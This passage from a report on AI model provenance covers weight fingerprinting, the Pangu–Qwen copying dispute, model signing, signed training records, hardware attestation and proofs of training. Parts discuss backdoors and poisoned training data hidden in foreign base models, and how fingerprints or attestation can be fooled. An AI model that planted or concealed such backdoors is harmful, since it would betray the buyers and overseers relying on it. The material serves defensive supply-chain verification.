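These averages are good evidence about the groups, but they can't establish the ancestry of any one model. With 15 neighbours, a Qwen share of 20.9% is about three models, while the catalogue's make-up would predict about two. Cisco's tool gave individual models between one and five Qwen neighbours in both the Qwen-based group and the group with NVIDIA's own weights, so a model with three could belong to either. When models were compared by their outputs, at least one Qwen-based model had no Qwen neighbours, while a model with NVIDIA's own weights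 had 38. Averaging over 22 or 27 models smooths out most of this variation, but an investigator testing a single model can't do that.

Neighbour counts are also an indirect way to investigate a single model, because a Qwen-based Nemotron model may be most similar to other Qwen-based Nemotron models, which count as NVIDIA's. If an agency suspected that a product descended from a particular Qwen model, comparing the two models' weights directly would be a better test. Even a close match wouldn't prove descent under the standard Chang and colleagues follow, which requires official documents, verification of the saved weights, or an authoritative third-party analysis.

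### The dispute over Huawei's Pangu

A public accusation in 2025 showed how hard it can be to settle whether one model descends from another. Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper claiming that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Both companies are Chinese, so the dispute was about credit and honesty rather than national origin.

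*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) measured how widely the weights vary within each layer's attention matrices, the parts of a model that relate each token to the others. Plotted layer by layer, these measurements form a curve for each model. The curves for Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, where 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. Most pairs among the twelve models compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7.

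Pangu is a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights, so it couldn't be a simple copy of a dense model with 14 billion. Yoon and colleagues proposed that Huawei had used upcycling, in which a developer copies a small model's weights into a larger design and continues training. They found similar curves in another pair of models, one of which Alibaba had openly upcycled from the other.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the claim on 5 July. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes the lab as saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". zhangxinyue (2025) reported that HonestAGI also pointed to an Alibaba copyright notice left in Huawei's published code. Huawei said it had used some open-source code and had followed the licences, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism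 claims*. That is a reasonable explanation for the notice, because a company can use another company's code to run a model without using its weights.

The correlation of 0.927 is harder to dismiss, because the same method was 99.6% accurate on LeaFBench in Zhang and Goldstein's comparison. But the correlation is not a p-value, and twelve models are too few to show how often unrelated ones reach a figure that high. Some pairs within the Qwen family had correlations of about 0.9, and Yoon and colleagues don't establish that all of those pairs share weights. Reducing each matrix to one number also discards most of the information in it. Yoon and colleagues also accused Huawei of fabricating its technical report, which no similarity score could prove.

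HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub. Bin Adil and Aamir say that the argument played out in the international press and no neutral party could rerun the numbers. Comparing individual units would have been more informative than further debate about the curves. Huawei could have offered even better evidence by letting an independent laboratory examine copies of the weights saved early in training, which would have shown whether the model began from random numbers.

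A neutral tester should also choose the method and inputs in advance. *SELF* (2025) reports that an accuser can make some fingerprints look alike by choosing the inputs used to calculate them. In one demonstration, this raised the measured similarity of a Qwen model and an unrelated Llama model from 28% to 95% without changing either model.

### Heavy retraining, merging and distillation

Comparing weights can reveal that two models are related even after a surprisingly large amount of further training. Zhu and colleagues identified Llemma as a related model, although its developers had trained it on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2. That is 37.5% of Llama 2's original training, close to the 40% in case C. Zhang and Goldstein report strong results even after trillions of additional tokens. If the developers in cases A, B and C handed over their weights, a tester could very probably link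 all three models to the foreign base.

Output comparisons are more fragile. Nikolić and colleagues warn that their method may miss a heavily retrained model. Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect the original order of the training data in an OLMo model after it was trained on 2.3 trillion more tokens, but they needed 256 million tokens of queries. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that, after continued pretraining, several existing fingerprints largely tracked whether two models had seen similar text rather than whether one descended from the other. A fingerprint derived from the random starting weights still correctly identified descent.

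Merged models have more than one parent, but the merging process leaves a simple pattern. If a developer averages the weights of two models, a sample of the merged weights is approximately the same average of samples from the parents:

y ≈ ax₁ + (1 − a)x₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the parents' samples, y is the merged model's, and a is the first parent's share. A tester who has all three samples can solve for a. Bin Adil and Aamir did this for a merge with a published recipe and came within 0.011 of the true shares. The method works less well when the possible parents are closely related to each other. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) looks for every ancestor of a model, including those further back in a chain of fine-tunes, at a chosen level of confidence.

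A weight test can't detect distillation if the student started from its own random weights. Zhu and colleagues explicitly count such a student as independent of its teacher, so the model in case D would pass the test. Its outputs might resemble the teacher's, but that would be weak evidence of descent. Zhang and Goldstein cite research showing that models of different origin often give nearly identical answers to open-ended prompts.

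If the government banned training on a foreign model's answers, it would therefore struggle to enforce the ban by testing finished models. If the order against DeepSeek covers models trained on DeepSeek's answers, officials would have to rely on the developer's records of who or what wrote its training text, preferably signed records that an outsider could check.

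## Signing and attesting a model's history

A developer that keeps records while training a model can document facts that comparing finished models can't establish, such as who wrote the training text. Buyers still need a reason to believe the records. Methods for providing one range from signing the finished files, which takes almost no time, to producing a mathematical proof, which takes about a thousand times as long as the training.

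### Hashing and signing the weights

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called a hash. Changing one weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. The developer in case B could identify its 64-gigabyte base model with a 64-character hash, and anyone with a copy of the weights could recompute the hash and check that it matches.

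A hash doesn't show who published a file, so the publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for this from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. A model usually comes as several files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer. The signing program hashes each file and signs the whole list, so the check fails if anyone swaps any of them.

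Sigstore, an open-source signing service, reduces the risk of signing-key theft by using short-lived keys linked to an identity the publisher already has. It also records each signature in a public log, as *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains.

NVIDIA has signed every model in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI. If NVIDIA signs a model built on Qwen, a valid signature shows that NVIDIA released those files and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't show that Qwen's weights were clean, and it covers the claim that Qwen was the base only if NVIDIA included that claim in the signed material.

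An employee could also alter a model after training but before its release. CoSAI therefore recommends signing the model as early as possible and again at publication. If the foreign developer never signed its base model, the importer can still hash the file it downloaded. The hash identifies the file the importer started from, but doesn't show whether someone had already tampered with it.

### Checking the copy that runs

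A signature protects a buyer only if somebody checks it. Companies that run models on many servers often have each server download the weights when it starts, and Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, reports that checking signatures at that point is still manual. The check need not cause much delay, since hashing the weights during the download added less than 0.1% to delivery time, although a separate check afterwards added as much as 53%. Kliukovkin has proposed an automatic check for KServe, an open-source system for serving models, but KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal in July 2026.

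Quantised copies leave a bigger gap, because each is a new file that the original signature doesn't cover. An outsider could check a copy by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes, but only with the same software settings. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of quantised models on Hugging Face and found that none recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the conversion.

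In a trial on four Qwen collections, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from the published information. After they supplied two missing settings, seven of eight quantised files matched exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. The records therefore need to include the conversion, especially since quantising brought censorship back in the smaller version of R1 1776. But if the full-precision weights contain a backdoor, repeating the conversion correctly may copy it.

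### Recording each stage of training

Signing the weights before and after training doesn't show how the developer got from one to the other. Suppose stage i of the training uses data Dᵢ and program Pᵢ to turn weights Wᵢ₋₁ into Wᵢ, where W₀ is the foreign base. If H is the hash function, the signed record of that stage is

Rᵢ = Sign[H(Wᵢ₋₁), H(Dᵢ), H(Pᵢ), H(Wᵢ), H(Rᵢ₋₁)]

The last item links each record to the one before it. To hide a stage in which it trained on a foreign model's answers, a developer would have to replace that stage's record and every later one. If the records are in a public log, outsiders could notice the change.

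Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, built a chain of this kind at Intel. Their software runs alongside the training job, hashes its inputs and outputs, and adds a signed record to a log that makes later changes visible. It added less than 8% to training time, but they tested it only on fine-tuning BERT and a small model that ranks search results.

These records are only as reliable as whoever makes them. If developer B controls the record-keeping software, B could leave out some of the data. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a neutral platform that makes the record instead. A developer uploads its data, base model and settings, and the platform runs the training and signs the record with its own key. Making the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes.

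The platform has to prevent developers from running their own code, which could falsify the record, so it offers only a few approved kinds of training, none of them for language models. Developer B couldn't use the platform for reinforcement learning, which needs custom practice tasks and graders. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that the platform accepts poisoned data if the format is valid.

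In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose recording a fuller list of facts, including random seeds, software versions, chip type and training logs. A company's systems would then automatically admit a model, block it or hold it for review, depending on the evidence. Tan and colleagues haven't yet published test results for this design.

### Hardware attestation

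Some processors can produce a signed report showing which program they are running. The program runs in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose memory the cloud company can't read or alter. When the program starts, the chip hashes the software and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The program can then add hashes of the base weights, the training data and the finished model to the signed report.

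This would let developer B prove which program it ran on which data without publishing the data. A buyer would have to trust the chip and inspect the program, but wouldn't have to take B's word for what it ran.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that this protected mode reduced training performance by 10% to 13% on one machine with eight chips. At that rate, a 12-day run on a thousand chips, roughly what case B needs, would take one or two days longer. The slowdown could be greater because B would need many machines, and the researchers didn't measure traffic between them. They also didn't measure the overhead of attestation itself.

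Attestation could help B's customers as well. They never receive the weights, so they can't check a signature on them, but a protected server could report the hash of the model it loaded. Asad and Grunseid estimate that running a model this way adds about 1% to 3% overhead if the software is set up well.

However, ordinary attestation covers only the program's starting state. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution*, warn that an attacker who exploits a bug in the running software could replace the weights after the chip has measured them. Their system also monitors the program while it runs. It made requests to simple decision trees take 7% longer on average and more than doubled the time for small neural networks, so it is hard to predict how much it would slow a large language model.

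The chips' security can fail too. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), researchers used software alone to extract the secret behind the attestation keys from an early generation of AMD's protected server chips. Someone with that secret could forge reports. Chips are also open to physical attacks, which designs such as *PAL*M* (2026), which attests properties of large generative models, don't try to prevent. A developer that trains on its own premises has physical access to the chips, so its reports deserve less trust than those from an independent data centre.

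### Proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a developer did a calculation correctly without revealing the data or weights or requiring anyone to trust a chip. The developer publishes a short code that commits it to particular weights and data. It then expresses the training calculations as equations and answers random challenges about them. A developer that had done a different calculation would almost certainly fail the challenges.

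The proof is quick to check but very slow to generate. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of adapter training takes two to four minutes for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. It also lists a system from *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) that needs 17 to 31 seconds per step, but on two to four chips and for a model of unstated size.

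Case A is small enough that a proof is at least imaginable. If each step covered 2,048 tokens, its 100 million tokens would take about 49,000 steps. At four minutes per step, the proof would take about four and a half months on one chip, though case A's model is larger than the ones in those tests. Case B's training took 12 days on a thousand chips, so at the same thousandfold ratio, the proof would take about 33 years on those chips.

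*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this computation by proving a finished model's test score instead of how it was trained. The developer commits to the model's weights before an auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer can't train for them. The developer then proves the score without revealing the weights. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main calculations took 131 seconds on a 512-token test.

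This would help a buyer who doesn't trust a seller's published scores. It wouldn't show which base model the seller used or rule out a hidden backdoor.

### A bill of materials for case B

A model bill of materials records the main facts about a model in one document. Software companies already use similar lists to find which of their products contain a faulty component, and the two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI models. The short example below is invented for case B, and its hashes are shortened.

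| Entry | What developer B writes | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Foreign model with 32 billion weights, hash 7c1e…a94d | Anyone can hash the public weights |
| Base model's data | 15 trillion tokens, contents not disclosed | The foreign developer's word |
| Added data | 60,000 coding tasks, hash 02bf…61c8 | B's signed training record |
| Teacher model | A second foreign model, which wrote 9,000 of the tasks | B's word, plus any saved request logs |
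| Reward model | An American open-weight model, hash b810…3d5e, used alongside automatic code tests | B's signed training record |
| Training operator | B, on rented chips in Virginia | Hardware attestation and the cloud company's records |
| Finished model | Hash e35a…0f72 | B's signature |
| Who can update it | Only B, with 30 days' notice to customers | B's contract and server access records |

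The teacher entry is the easiest to falsify. A hash shows that B used a particular file of tasks, but not who wrote them, so B could claim that its own staff did. Lying about the base model would be much harder, because a tester with access to B's weights could compare them with the foreign model's.

The list also needs the signed training records behind it. *Agentic process evidence* makes a similar point about software, where a list of components doesn't show how they were assembled. Tan and colleagues would attach the evidence to the list so that a buyer could check both at once.

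If another company later fine-tunes B's model, it can add its own entries and pass on B's. Its customers would then learn about the foreign base even if they had never heard of B. This would help sellers who now build on renamed models without knowing where those models came from. But if one supplier refused to pass on its records, later buyers would no longer receive the full history.

### The training run the importer didn't witness

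The model in case B could have a backdoor even if every record is accurate. The first record, R₁, begins with the hash of W₀, the foreign weights. The hash identifies the file but doesn't show how the foreign developer trained it. A signature from that developer wouldn't help much, because the developer could sign a backdoored model as easily as a clean one.

The simplest remedy is for the base model's developer to publish signed records of its data and training. CoSAI argues that buyers can stop trusting a publisher they catch in a false statement. The records would help if an outsider had poisoned the data, because researchers would know where to look. But a developer that planted a backdoor would leave it out of the records. Hardware attestation would make that harder, but only if the developer used it during the original training run, because it can't be added afterwards.

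Another developer could try to reproduce the training from the same data, program and random numbers. For the invented base model, that would take about ten weeks on the thousand chips in case B. Getting exactly the same weights would also be difficult, because computers round numbers slightly differently and these differences can grow over a long run. Liu and Tsai had trouble reproducing even a file conversion for this reason.

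An auditor could save money by repeating only a few stretches of the training run, starting from weights the developer saved along the way. Xia and colleagues note that this gives statistical evidence rather than proof, and Chantasantitam and colleagues say attackers can defeat such schemes.

Even a perfect reproduction would show only that the stated data and program produce those weights. If the data contained poisoned documents, the reproduced model would have the same backdoor. Someone would still have to search trillions of tokens to find them, and there might be only a few hundred.

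An importer could avoid the foreign developer altogether by starting from a fully open base such as OLMo or Pythia, whose makers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. Outside researchers can search the data for problems before anyone reports one, and if the model later behaves strangely, they can look for the text that caused it. This gives a buyer much better evidence than a signature on weights of unknown history, though it doesn't guarantee a clean model. The buyer may also have to accept a less capable model.

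*When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis which found that only 14% of 159,000 models on Hugging Face had disclosed training datasets.

### What governments and buyers ask for

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed documentation duties. The provider of a general-purpose model must describe how it trained the model, where the data came from and how much compute it used. It must also give useful information to companies that build on the model and publish a summary of the training content. The EU's voluntary code of practice adds a form for recording the base model's name and, where available, evidence of authenticity such as a hash.

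These duties are weakest for the foreign base model, where an importer most needs them. The exemption for open-source models can cover the base, and developer C would have to document only its own changes. The Act also relies on written statements and doesn't require providers to sign training records or use attested hardware.

American rules require less information about a model's history. In December 2025, the White House budget office told federal agencies to obtain basic documents, such as model cards, from sellers of language models, and to update their purchasing policies by March 2026. A model card can name the base model, but sellers normally write their own cards. Section 1532 doesn't require a bill of materials, and the House committees have only recommended one. GSA's June draft would add disclosure duties.

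Private buyers can ask for more. Chang and colleagues suggest that purchasing contracts require a model bill of materials, backed by technical checks proportionate to the risk. A customer of developer B could reasonably demand signed training records, the hash of the base model and notice of every update, because B already has that information or could easily collect it. Neither the customer nor B can demand the same from the foreign developer, which may never have dealt with either of them.
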